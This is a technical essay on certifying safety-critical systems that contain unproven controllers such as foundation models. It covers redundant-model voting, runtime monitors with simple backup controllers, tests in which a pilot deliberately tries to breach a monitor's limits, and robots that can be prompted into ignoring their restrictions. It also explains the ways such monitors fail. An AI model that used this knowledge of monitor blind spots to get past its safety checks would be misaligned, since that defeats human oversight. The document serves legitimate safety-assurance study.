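Suppose that two models choose among five fault codes and each is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the four wrong codes, they would agree on a wrong code in 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0001 of cases. At one question per flight hour, that is a tenth of the 10⁻³ per hour tolerated for a minor failure. But if the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, and they choose the same wrong code in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the rate is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.006. That is 60 times higher and exceeds the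 limit.

The comparison is still useful. In the second case, it catches 70% of the first model's errors while withholding an answer to 2.4% of questions. That is acceptable if a mechanic can look up those cases, much as the A310's crew can land without the flaps, but not if the aircraft needs an answer immediately. Voting among repeated answers from one model can also remove errors that come from random word choice, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

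An integrator can claim the reduction it has measured on questions from its own use, with human-checked answers. By the 3/n rule, supporting a shared-error rate of 10⁻³ takes 3,000 such questions with no shared errors. Using the second model's answers as the answer key would save work, but it would count every shared mistake as a success. Testing programs against each other, as some advocates of N-version programming proposed, has the same flaw.

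A second model used as a check should answer before it sees the first model's answer, which might otherwise influence it. It should also have different evidence where possible, just as the 777 has three altimeters as well as three computers. A misleading document, like those in the radiology trial, may mislead both models even if they are different. If one model reads the mechanic's description and the other reads only the sensor data, a misleading sentence in the description can reach only one of them.

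## Runtime monitors with a simple backup controller

Every lane of the 777's flight computers does the whole job, so every lane needs the highest assurance. Engineers can avoid much of that assurance work by pairing a complex controller with a far simpler one whose only task is to keep the aircraft safe, a design called the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, quote computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 summary of the design, "using simplicity to control complexity", and trace the name to a 1998 paper on control systems.

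### Switching while recovery is still possible

The design has four parts:

- A complex controller flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network, a commercial autopilot or a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A backup controller performs one simple manoeuvre, such as levelling off, which engineers have verified thoroughly.
- A runtime monitor watches the aircraft and predicts whether it is about to lose the chance to recover.
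- A switch passes on the commands of one controller or the other.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the switching rule as a short algorithm. The monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would put the aircraft a moment later, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. If the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over at once. Because the monitor only passes commands that leave the aircraft in a state from which the backup still works, the backup is available whenever a later command fails the test.

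The monitor only has to establish that the aircraft can recover from a command, not that the command is a good one. But it has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres. It can climb at up to 6 m/s and accelerate upwards at up to 4 m/s². The sensors, monitor and switch together take half a second to react, and the backup can then slow the climb at 3 m/s². The altimeter may be wrong by up to 2 metres. The monitor must be designed for the worst case, in which the complex controller accelerates the drone upwards as fast as it can during that half second, up to the maximum climb rate.

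| Climb rate when the monitor decides | Height gained during the delay | Height gained while slowing down | Altimeter margin | Latest safe height for switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 2 m | 116.8 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.7 m | 2 m | 113.8 m |
| 6 m/s | 3.0 m | 6.0 m | 2 m | 109.0 m |

The height gained while slowing down is the square of the climb rate at the end of the delay, divided by twice the deceleration. In the last row, this is 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 metres. If the monitor acted only when the drone reached 120 metres at full climb, the drone would rise to 129 metres.

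Engineers can calculate a table like this in advance for a simple vehicle. For a more complicated vehicle, the monitor simulates the recovery in flight, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If control returns as soon as the drone drops below the switching height, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. Many systems therefore keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition.

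### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International published a standard for this design, F3269, in 2017 and revised it as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). It is meant for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, including machine learning and off-the-shelf products. Its examples include car components with a long service history and industrial components whose source code is unavailable. The standard adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backup. This fourth trusted part checks sensor data for consistency before the other three use it.

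Nagarajan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff and worked on the revision, say the trusted parts need the same assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a neural network does a level A job, its monitor and backup must meet level A. The integrator still has to produce level A evidence, but for a few small programs with written requirements rather than for the network.

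The integrator also has to check that, at every point where the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the vehicle safe. Where either is missing, the integrator has to develop one or forbid operation. For example, a drone whose only backup is to land straight down could fly over a field but not over a busy road.

For users of foundation models, the standard's most attractive feature is that it aims to let integrators change the complex function after approval with little change to the approval itself. Hobbs and colleagues likewise note that engineers need not verify the monitor again when the complex controller changes. This would help users whose suppliers replace their models every few months.

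The quality of the model would still matter with a monitor and backup in place. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the controller. Suppose a controller heads for a catastrophic limit once in 1,000 hours. To keep accidents below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor and backup can fail on at most one in a million of those occasions. If a worse controller does it every hour, they can fail on at most one in a billion. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated activations during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

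Several monitors can also trigger different responses at once. For example, an aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft then crosses the airspace boundary. A single integrated monitor could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop.

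### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier.

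Here the pilot is the complex controller. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a small buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It performs the same manoeuvre every time, which makes it easier to verify and for pilots to trust.

False alarms shaped the design of Auto GCAS as much as collisions did. The F-16 had previously carried six warning systems, but Amy Burns, who worked on Auto GCAS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not changed the accident rate. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and conscious ones often ignored the systems or switched them off because they warned too early. The developers therefore ranked the requirements for Auto GCAS in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions.

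To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a later activation is not a nuisance. One pilot thought that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. Engineers carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test programme, according to Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, and later adjusted the predictions and buffers to reduce nuisance activations further.

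The short margin leaves little room for bad data. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it does not activate when a system it depends on has failed. It is also inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98% reliable. That reliability is a great help to pilots, who seldom fly towards the ground by mistake, but it would be far too low for a monitor guarding a controller that did so every week.

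### Attacking the limits in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 modified for testing new flight controls. In 2023, learned controllers flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a monitor called Guardrails on the same aircraft in 2024. A human pilot flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits.

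Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the backup's instead of switching between them. The aircraft receives (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the backup's, where λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which recovery is possible. If the pilot commands 3 g, the backup commands 1 g and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives 2.5 g. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its height.

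| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load went past the limit by fractions of a g |
| Height between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside but bobbed up and down near the floor |
| A boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then kept trying to roll towards it | The aircraft turned and flew alongside the boundary |
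| Map boundary, floor and g limits together | Attacked them repeatedly for ten minutes | The boundary and floor held, with slight excesses in g |

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. By the 95% bound used for service history, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so the flights show that the method can work on a real jet but not how reliably. Singletary and colleagues also found that the system began to intervene earlier than necessary near the floor. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

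The small excesses in g occurred even though Guardrails comes with a mathematical proof of safety. The proof applies to a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point in still air whose controls respond with a simple lag. The real controls responded in a more complicated way and overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails had no limit to prevent this, and a monitor protects only against the dangers its designers specified.

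Pilots' attempts to defeat a monitor are also reasonable evidence of how it would handle a learned controller, because the monitor does the same calculation regardless of where the commands come from. However, a learned controller might find combinations of commands that no pilot would think to try.

### What the method needs from the task

These systems can tolerate an unproven controller because engineers can define the unsafe region, sensors can detect early enough that the aircraft is approaching it, and a safe fallback exists from every permitted state. These are features of the task, so whether a foundation model can replace that controller depends mainly on the job it is given.

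| The model's job | Can engineers define what is unsafe? | Can sensors detect it in time? | Is there a safe fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone around a site | Yes, as limits on height, speed and distance | Usually | Hover or land, if the battery and the ground below allow it |
| Naming a fault from a maintenance log | Only as "the wrong fault" | No, because a wrong code looks like a right one | Yes, a mechanic can look it up |
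| Reading an air traffic clearance to a pilot | Partly, for example a height below the terrain | Only if the original clearance is also available as data | Ask the controller to repeat it, if there is time |

For the drone, the 109-metre rule works whether the commands come from a conventional autopilot or a language model. The model's slowness matters little as long as the monitor and backup run separately at full speed. If the monitor relied on a language model that took three seconds to respond, the drone could climb 18 metres before it responded, and the maximum safe height for switching to the backup at full climb would fall to 94 metres.

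### Robots that take instructions in ordinary language

DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds work on robots that use foundation models through its SAFRON programme (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments). Applications closed in January 2025. DARPA says foundation models let robots interpret instructions in everyday language and carry them out in places that were not set up for them, whereas earlier autonomous systems had narrow tasks and precise operating conditions. It considers current assurance methods inadequate for these robots because the models may produce false information, show unwarranted confidence in their reasoning, or be prompted into ignoring their restrictions.

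Speed and distance limits catch only some of these errors. A monitor will trigger if a robot misinterprets an instruction and drives towards a wall, but not if it brings a mechanic the wrong bolt, because the robot stays within every limit on its motion.

In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed a broader scheme, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. The scheme divides the work into design, testing and verification, and a Simplex layer uses the results while the machine runs. Foundation models help interpret scenes and plan actions but do not control the machine directly. Their output goes into an explicit description of the world, which lists objects, positions, relationships and how uncertain each entry is. Ordinary software can check rules against this description, but not against raw pixels. Testing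 then shows how close to a limit the machine can safely go before the backup has to take over.

The proposal is a research agenda, and its hardest problem is producing an accurate description of the world. Auto GCAS gets its terrain from a stored map and its position largely from satellite navigation. A robot working among people has to detect them, usually with a learned vision model. If that model misses a person, the description will omit them, and both the controller and the monitor will treat the path as clear. Proving the monitor's code correct does not prevent this common-cause failure. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is only as valid as the description it uses, and want components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, but a model that is confidently wrong will not do so.

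In *Fighting AI with AI*, NASA researchers Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose a monitor that itself depends on an AI model. In their example, a rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. Their software turns this rule into a small, exact state machine, but a vision-language model, which compares images with text, determines whether the rover is on the path and whether a cone is present. The model accepts a caption such as "on the path" if the caption's similarity score with the image is above 0.4. If a score is wrong, the monitor can give the wrong result even when the state machine is correct. Such a monitor can help developers search recorded video for problems, but it does not meet the requirement for a simple trusted device.

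For some dangers, a cruder sensor is better. A laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes within a metre does not need to recognise people, so the monitor needs no learned model. In exchange, the integrator accepts more false alarms, because the scanner will also stop the robot for boxes and doors.

### When the answer is the hazard

Choosing a fault code or reading out a clearance presents nearly the opposite problem from steering an aircraft. The fallback is often easy, because the system can withhold the answer and leave the question to a person, but it is hard to tell when it should.

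Suppose an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to descend to 7,000 feet and a language model tells the pilot 6,000. Format and range checks will accept both numbers. A terrain check will catch the error only if there is a mountain in the way, and the danger may instead be another aircraft at 6,000 feet. To detect the error reliably, a monitor would need the original clearance in a form that ordinary code can read, but then the system could display the clearance without using the model. Diagnosis has the same problem, because a program that could always recognise the right diagnosis could be used to make the diagnosis itself.

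Zheng and colleagues recognise that a monitor cannot check a property that depends on information unavailable at the time, on the future, or on a calculation too slow to finish in time. For example, whether a mechanic's log describes fault 3 or fault 4 may depend on the condition of a part that nobody has opened yet.

An integrator could instead place the monitor later, at the point where a wrong answer affects the aircraft's motion. If the mistaken clearance sends the aircraft towards a hill, a ground collision system may still prevent the crash. But existing safety systems were designed as a last defence against occasional human mistakes. A model that added many more mistakes would offset part of that protection, as in the earlier calculation with the worse controller. For many wrong answers, there is also no later stage at which such a monitor could catch the error. If a mechanic replaces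 the wrong part on the model's advice, there is no dangerous movement to detect until the original fault appears in flight.

### Proving the trusted parts correct

Because the system's safety depends on the monitor, Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need checking too. It is better to keep the trusted parts small enough to verify completely, if possible with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use such proofs in place of some tests.

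Formal verification used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that it had worked with a company called Theorem and used its Claude model to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases the model first had to repair bugs it had found. Engineers do not need to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a separate checker accepts or rejects each step.

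These proofs cover less than an aircraft monitor requires. For example, some of them show that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. For the drone, the integrator would also want to prove that the monitor always switches by the heights in the table. The same method looks promising for this because the monitor is a short program with an exact rule.

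Somebody still has to state the right rule. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model may write a specification that is consistent but misses what the engineers meant. To address this, Mavridou and colleagues have a language model offer several precise readings of a requirement, and the engineer chooses between them by looking at example sequences of events that the readings treat differently.

The proof also relies on figures from outside the program, such as the rate at which the drone can slow its climb, 3 m/s². If a heavier battery reduces this to 2 m/s², the drone needs 9 metres to stop climbing instead of 6, and even a perfectly verified monitor will switch to the backup controller up to 3 metres too late. To complete a formal proof, engineers must at least write such assumptions down, including any similar to the unchecked limit on horizontal velocity that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane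 4.

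## A phone processor on Mars: accepting residual risk

Monitors, partitions and backups reduce risk but do not remove it. Engineers call the remainder residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. NASA accepted a large residual risk when it sent Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing about 1.8 kilograms, to Mars with a smartphone processor. The Perseverance rover, which carried Ingenuity there in 2021, had main computers based on hardware from 1997.

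### What the phone chip did

Balaram, Canham and colleagues (2018), in *Mars Helicopter Technology Demonstrator*, describe how the design divided the work.

| Part | Usual market | Job on the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 801 | Smartphones | Estimates speed by tracking features in camera images; handles commands, data and radio |
| Two Texas Instruments processors | Car safety systems | Keep the helicopter stable, with one in control and the other ready to take over |
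| Field-programmable gate array | Military equipment, with the same silicon as a radiation-tolerant version | Manages power, sensors, motors and most of the fault protection |

Each car processor has two cores that run the same program and compare results at every clock cycle. If the results differ, the gate array switches control to the other processor and restarts the faulty one. The design had only one phone chip, although the helicopter needed the chip's speed estimates to land gently. The sturdier parts could restart the chip after a fault, but they had little to check its estimates against.

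NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the helicopter with about 200 commercial parts. In space, a single particle can cause latch-up, a surge of current that may destroy a chip. *Mission Assurance Approaches and Results for a Proposed Commercial Off-the Shelf (COTS)* (Allen, Adell and colleagues, 2020) reports that JPL tested 30 of the parts for latch-up and similar damage. Seven of the 14 parts that had to run during the flight to Mars failed a stricter test. Four of the other 16 failed a milder test, meant for the surface, where the planet and its atmosphere block much of the radiation. JPL replaced failed parts where it could. Two had no replacement, but their latch-up was not destructive, so JPL limited the current those parts could draw.

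JPL chose the milder test to give a 99.99% chance of avoiding permanent radiation faults during ten hours of operation on the surface. That number is useful to whoever has to accept the risk, but it covers only one cause of failure. Qualcomm (2021) says it also measured how its parts degraded under radiation so that JPL could model the risk.

Flight was harder to test. In 2016 a lighter prototype flew in a chamber of thin carbon dioxide, with its power supply and computers on the ground. The final helicopter was too heavy to fly in Earth's gravity unless a line from above took part of its weight. Balaram and colleagues point out that no test on Earth could fully reproduce flight conditions on Mars, and that the control system had to work the first time.

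### Seventy-two flights

NASA planned up to five flights in 30 days, but Ingenuity made 72 in almost three years. According to The Space Review, most of the team wanted to keep pushing the helicopter's limits to the end. The last flight, in January 2024, took it over steep sand ripples with few visible features. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the most likely explanation is that the navigation system found too little to track, and the helicopter landed with too much sideways speed and broke its blades.

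The designers had intended the navigation system for flat, pebbly ground. As with Ariane 5, the failure came from using working equipment outside the conditions it was designed for, and the 99.99% figure did not cover this failure. The phone chip was still running almost a year later, which is encouraging, though we cannot learn much from one helicopter about how often such chips fail.

### The same chip on the rover

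Tim Canham, software lead for the Ingenuity helicopter, told IEEE Spectrum (2021) that JPL could accept more risk because the helicopter was a technology demonstration. It had no scientific data to collect, so NASA would have lost an experiment if it crashed. The Perseverance rover, by contrast, is on a multi-billion-dollar mission to collect rock samples. Allen and colleagues list "do no harm" among the helicopter's challenges, presumably referring mainly to the rover.

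The rover now uses a phone chip too, under stricter conditions. The box that relayed Ingenuity's messages contains another Snapdragon 801, which can locate the rover by comparing its photographs with orbital maps. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, describe how JPL introduced this method in stages. In the first full trials, the rover did not act on the results. In January 2025, two runs gave positions 1 millimetre apart, and the engineers treated even that difference as a failure. They later found damaged bits in the chip's memory.

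The software now avoids the memory known to be bad and runs the calculation at least twice. A radiation-hardened computer accepts the position only if two results agree to within 10 centimetres. In February 2026, a corrupted image caused the first attempt to fail, but the next two results matched and the rover updated its position.

Repeating the calculation catches random memory errors, but a flaw in the algorithm could give the same wrong position every time. The evidence against such a flaw is that the algorithm correctly located all 264 earlier stops when tested on their data. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%.

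### Risk classes and rules for parts

NASA sorts its robotic missions into four risk tolerance classes, from A (the least tolerance) to D. Under *NPR 8705.4A*, which the current directive, *NPR 8705.4B*, replaced, a Mission Directorate (a headquarters division responsible for missions) decided how much risk and uncertainty a project could accept. According to Leitner's *Risk Classification and Risk based Safety and Mission Assurance* (2014), Class A is for missions whose failure would have extreme consequences for public safety or major national science goals. Canham put the rovers in Class B.

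The classes let NASA risk its own equipment and science. They do not apply to human spaceflight, and a low class does not relax the protection of staff or the public. Leitner (2024), in *SMA for highly constrained projects*, lists not injuring people as a top priority even for projects with little money.

The class also affects the choice of electronic parts. Under its baseline rules, NASA prefers parts made to military specifications. Missions in classes A to C typically use commercial parts only after extra screening (testing to remove weak parts). For Class D, NASA's guidance is to use commercial parts without the extra screening.

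The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which reviews technical problems across the agency, studied whether this extra screening is necessary. Leitner, Petrick and colleagues summarise the findings in *Approaches for Phasing Commercial-Off-The-Shelf Electronic Parts into NASA Missions*. The Center received no evidence that commercial parts were less reliable than parts meeting the agency's requirements. It recommended buying from established manufacturers with automated, high-volume production and documented quality control. If a project relies mainly on the manufacturer's data, it should run the complete system for 500 to 1,000 hours, the last 200 without a failure. Managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risks. Where a single failure would be critical, projects should consider military parts or redundancy.

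Leitner and colleagues at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center go further. They argue that a manufacturer producing millions of parts has a commercial reason to find and remove defects, while makers of low-volume military parts have less opportunity to learn from experience. Military screening may also stress a commercial part in ways it wasn't designed for, which can shorten its life while giving engineers false confidence. One of their examples is Raven, an International Space Station payload that cost over $20 million. Commercial parts made up 99% of its computer, which had worked for nearly four years.

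Others at NASA disagree, and the study found opinions ranging from "high risk" to "no elevated risk" for unscreened parts in critical systems. NASA cannot see inside commercial factories, quality varies between manufacturers, and few parts of any kind are designed for space. JPL's tests, in which 11 of 30 parts failed, are a good reason not to rely on a manufacturer's reputation. Goddard replies that military parts may not tolerate radiation either, so engineers should design circuits to withstand it and test where they lack data.

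The flight record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Goddard's total of 15,324 years in orbit for one family of computers adds up the operating time of each commercial part. Even if none had failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2 per 10,000 part-years. At that rate, a computer with 1,500 such parts, any of which could stop it, might fail every three or four years. That may be good enough for a Class D mission, and NASA (2023) reports that commercial parts have become more common in Class D and below.

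High volume gives an integrator much less assurance about a language model than about a chip, even when millions of customers have used the model. Chips of one type vary slightly, and the manufacturer can test each one against a specification and count the defects. Every copy of a model has the same weights, however, and its supplier has no full specification to test against.

### Half the cost for thirty times the risk

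Krodel describes an older decision of this kind, from a 1994 paper on a laboratory experiment for the space shuttle. The experiment was to fly once and posed no risk to the astronauts, so the team lowered its required reliability from the usual 99.9% to 97.0%. The team could then use many commercial components, which it projected would cut costs by about half.

The permitted chance of failure rose 30-fold, from 0.1% to 3%. If the experiment originally cost C and its results were worth V, the team saved 0.5C and gave up an expected 0.029V, so the change paid off unless the results were worth more than about 17 times the original cost. For the original price, the team could have built two cheap versions. If they failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.03² = 99.91%, slightly higher than the 99.9% for a single expensive one. This calculation would not hold if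 both versions shared a design fault, and it leaves out the cost of a second place on the shuttle.

This calculation is legitimate because the same people stood to lose the experiment and save the money. If a 3% failure rate had meant a 3% chance of injuring an astronaut, the savings could not have justified it.

### Who may accept a risk

Whoever accepts a risk needs an estimate of it and needs to know what that estimate leaves out. In *Expanding Space Design Options Using COTS*, a guide for the space industry, Hogan (2023) determines how much risk the programme tolerates before selecting protective measures. Engineers who select the measures first may be tempted to call whatever risk is left acceptable.

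A named person must also have the authority to refuse the residual risk. Otherwise a supplier can leave safety to the integrator, the integrator can leave it to the operator, and the operator can assume the supplier tested the product. The person who signs should be able to stop the project and answer for the result.

Controlling a budget does not give a manager the right to endanger strangers. People's consent can justify exposing them to some risks, if they understand those risks and have a real alternative. Compensation can repair a financial loss but does little for someone who has died. When the people exposed can neither consent nor be adequately compensated, either the possible harm must be small or a public authority must decide for them.

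| Use | Who would suffer from a failure | Who accepts the risk | Can those exposed refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars helicopter | NASA and its funders | NASA's managers | Yes |
| Airliner | Passengers, crew and people below | The regulator, by applying public rules | Passengers can stay at home; people below cannot |
| Medical advice from a model | The patient | The clinic, within the regulator's rules | Only if they know about the model and can get other care |
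| Controls of a town's water supply | The residents | The operator, within the regulator's rules | Hardly, short of moving away |

NASA has accepted the risk of using a foundation model on a mission. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude used orbital images to choose waypoints for two drives by Perseverance, of 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Human drivers also reviewed the route and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, made only minor changes, including one because ground photographs that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly.

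Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did an earlier one, Spirit, in 2009. Two successful drives are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, so the case for accepting the risk rested on the checks. NASA could also accept a failure that a hospital could not, because a stuck rover injures nobody.

### Fixed targets and reasonable practicability

Civil aviation uses fixed targets, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, whereas British safety law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also normally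 considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for members of the public.

Suppose an accident at a plant would kill ten people, and a precaution would reduce its yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 20 years, the precaution would prevent an expected 10 × 0.00009 × 20 = 0.018 deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £36,000. If it also treats a cost above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it should pay up to £360,000 for the precaution. The law fixes neither the £2 million nor the factor of ten, so experts can disagree about how much the operator should pay.

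With a fixed target, every applicant faces the same standard and engineers know when they may stop. Once they have met the target, though, they have little reason to add a cheap precaution. For a language model, the larger difficulty is showing that it meets the target at all.

ALARP is easier to start applying. If a second model catches 70% of the first one's errors at little cost, the operator should add it, even if nobody knows the total risk. By the same reasoning, the operator may also have to shorten the list of permitted outputs or add a human check. But an operator could take every reasonably practicable precaution and still have a dangerous system. Proving that the risk is below ALARP's upper limit takes the same kind of evidence as proving that it meets a fixed target, although the limit is usually less strict.

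### When refusing the tool costs lives

Patients and residents also face risks when a regulator refuses a new tool. When the F-16's ground collision system was needed, the pilot was often unconscious in a dive, so rejecting the system because it was only 98% reliable would have killed people.

The same argument can apply to a language model in a clinic with too few doctors. Suppose nurses there miss 20 of every 1,000 emergencies, and a model given the same cases misses 12, including 7 that the nurses also miss.

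| Who decides | Emergencies missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 20 |
| Model alone | 12 |
| Either one can send the patient to hospital | 7 |

If the regulator bans the model because it misses 12 emergencies, the clinic will keep missing 20. If the clinic replaces the nurses with the model, it will catch 13 emergencies that the nurses would have missed but miss five that they would have caught. Those five patients are worse off because of the change, and they have a valid complaint despite the net gain of eight. Using both the nurses and the model is safest in this example, although it sends more healthy people to hospital. A fair comparison therefore has to include the best available combination as well as present practice.

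The comparison also needs measurements from where the clinic will use the model, ideally from a clinical trial. An average can hide a group of patients for whom the model is worse. One bad update could also affect every clinic on the same day, whereas nurses in different clinics make different mistakes. If nurses come to rely on the model, they may catch fewer emergencies themselves, which would raise the seven in the table.

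The F-16 system acted only when a crash was imminent, so it had few opportunities to cause an accident that would not have happened anyway. A model that only adds warnings to a nurse's own judgement has nearly the same advantage, unlike one that can overrule the nurse and send a patient home.

The case for accepting an imperfect model is strongest when the patient would otherwise get no timely care, knows this, and agrees to use the model. It is much weaker when a clinic has enough nurses and wants the model so it can employ fewer of them, because the clinic would keep the savings while its patients took the risk.

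## European aviation guidance on off-the-shelf machine-learning models

The regulator decides on the public's behalf which risks are acceptable for an airliner. In March 2024, EASA published Concept Paper Issue 02, a guide to machine learning in aviation. Section C.3.1.13 describes the evidence EASA would expect for a machine-learning model that someone else had trained.

The concept paper gives companies a first set of objectives to work towards while EASA writes formal rules. It is not law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. Issue 02 covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that act under a person's oversight (Level 2). EASA left large language models for later issues, so applying the section to one is an extrapolation. The section still gives a good idea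 of what an integrator would have to provide.

### Learning assurance

EASA's counterpart to development assurance is learning assurance. EASA's definition, given in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, amounts to planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on inputs it did not see in training), and cope with noise and unusual conditions.

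Engineers cannot trace a trained model's weights to written requirements, so EASA instead has the integrator define an operational design domain (ODD), a precise description of the conditions the model should handle, and show that the model performs well throughout it. The ODD is EASA's version of the operating envelope. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a method for deriving one. The developer first describes how people will use the system, then the conditions the whole system will encounter, and then which functions the learned part will perform. The worked example is collision avoidance, where many of the conditions are quantities such as speed and distance.

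### Three objectives for reused models

EASA wrote three objectives specifically for reuse:

- **RU-01:** The integrator assesses the impact of reusing the model. It compares the model's intended behaviour, ODD and performance with what the new use needs. It also checks that the documentation is adequate, that the licence allows the use, and what level of development rigour the use demands.
- **RU-02:** The integrator analyses the model's functions to confirm that they fit the requirements and architecture of the part that will contain it.
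- **RU-03:** The integrator analyses the functions it will not use and prepares to deactivate them.

RU-01 addresses the mistake behind the Ariane 5 failure. EASA warns that a model may perform badly if its task or ODD changes.

EASA also divides commercial models into two categories. The integrator has to convert a category 1 model into a form that runs on the target computer. A category 2 model is ready to run, for example as a software library, and has already been verified on a target platform. A closed language model, which the integrator can reach only through the supplier's online interface, fits neither category well. It is ready to run, but on the supplier's servers, and the integrator may have no evidence that anyone verified it there to an aviation standard.

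### A closed model against the objectives

Suppose an integrator wants a closed language model to read maintenance logs and choose one of five fault codes. The table treats the model as category 2, the more lenient choice.

| Objectives | Subject | Prospects for a closed language model |
|---|---|---|
| RU-01 | Assessing the reuse | Achievable, but likely to expose missing documents |
| RU-02 | Checking that the functions fit | Achievable for a narrow task, by testing |
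| RU-03 | Deactivating unused functions | No known means |
| DA-02, DA-05 to DA-10 | Requirements and architecture of the part containing the model | Achievable, because the integrator writes them for its own use |
| DA-03, DA-04 | The ODD and the quality of the test data | Achievable if inputs come from a fixed form; doubtful for free text |
| DM-01 to DM-05, DM-07 | Collecting, labelling, preparing and checking test data | Achievable with the integrator's own records |
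| DM-06, LM-02 | Dividing data into training and test sets; requirements for training | Do not apply |
| LM-01 | Description of the model's architecture | Needs the supplier |
| LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11 | How the supplier trained the model, and the expected results | May rest on the supplier's documents |
| LM-09, LM-10, LM-12 to LM-15 | Verifying the trained model | Do not apply in category 2 |
| IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Converting the model for the target computer | Do not apply in category 2 |
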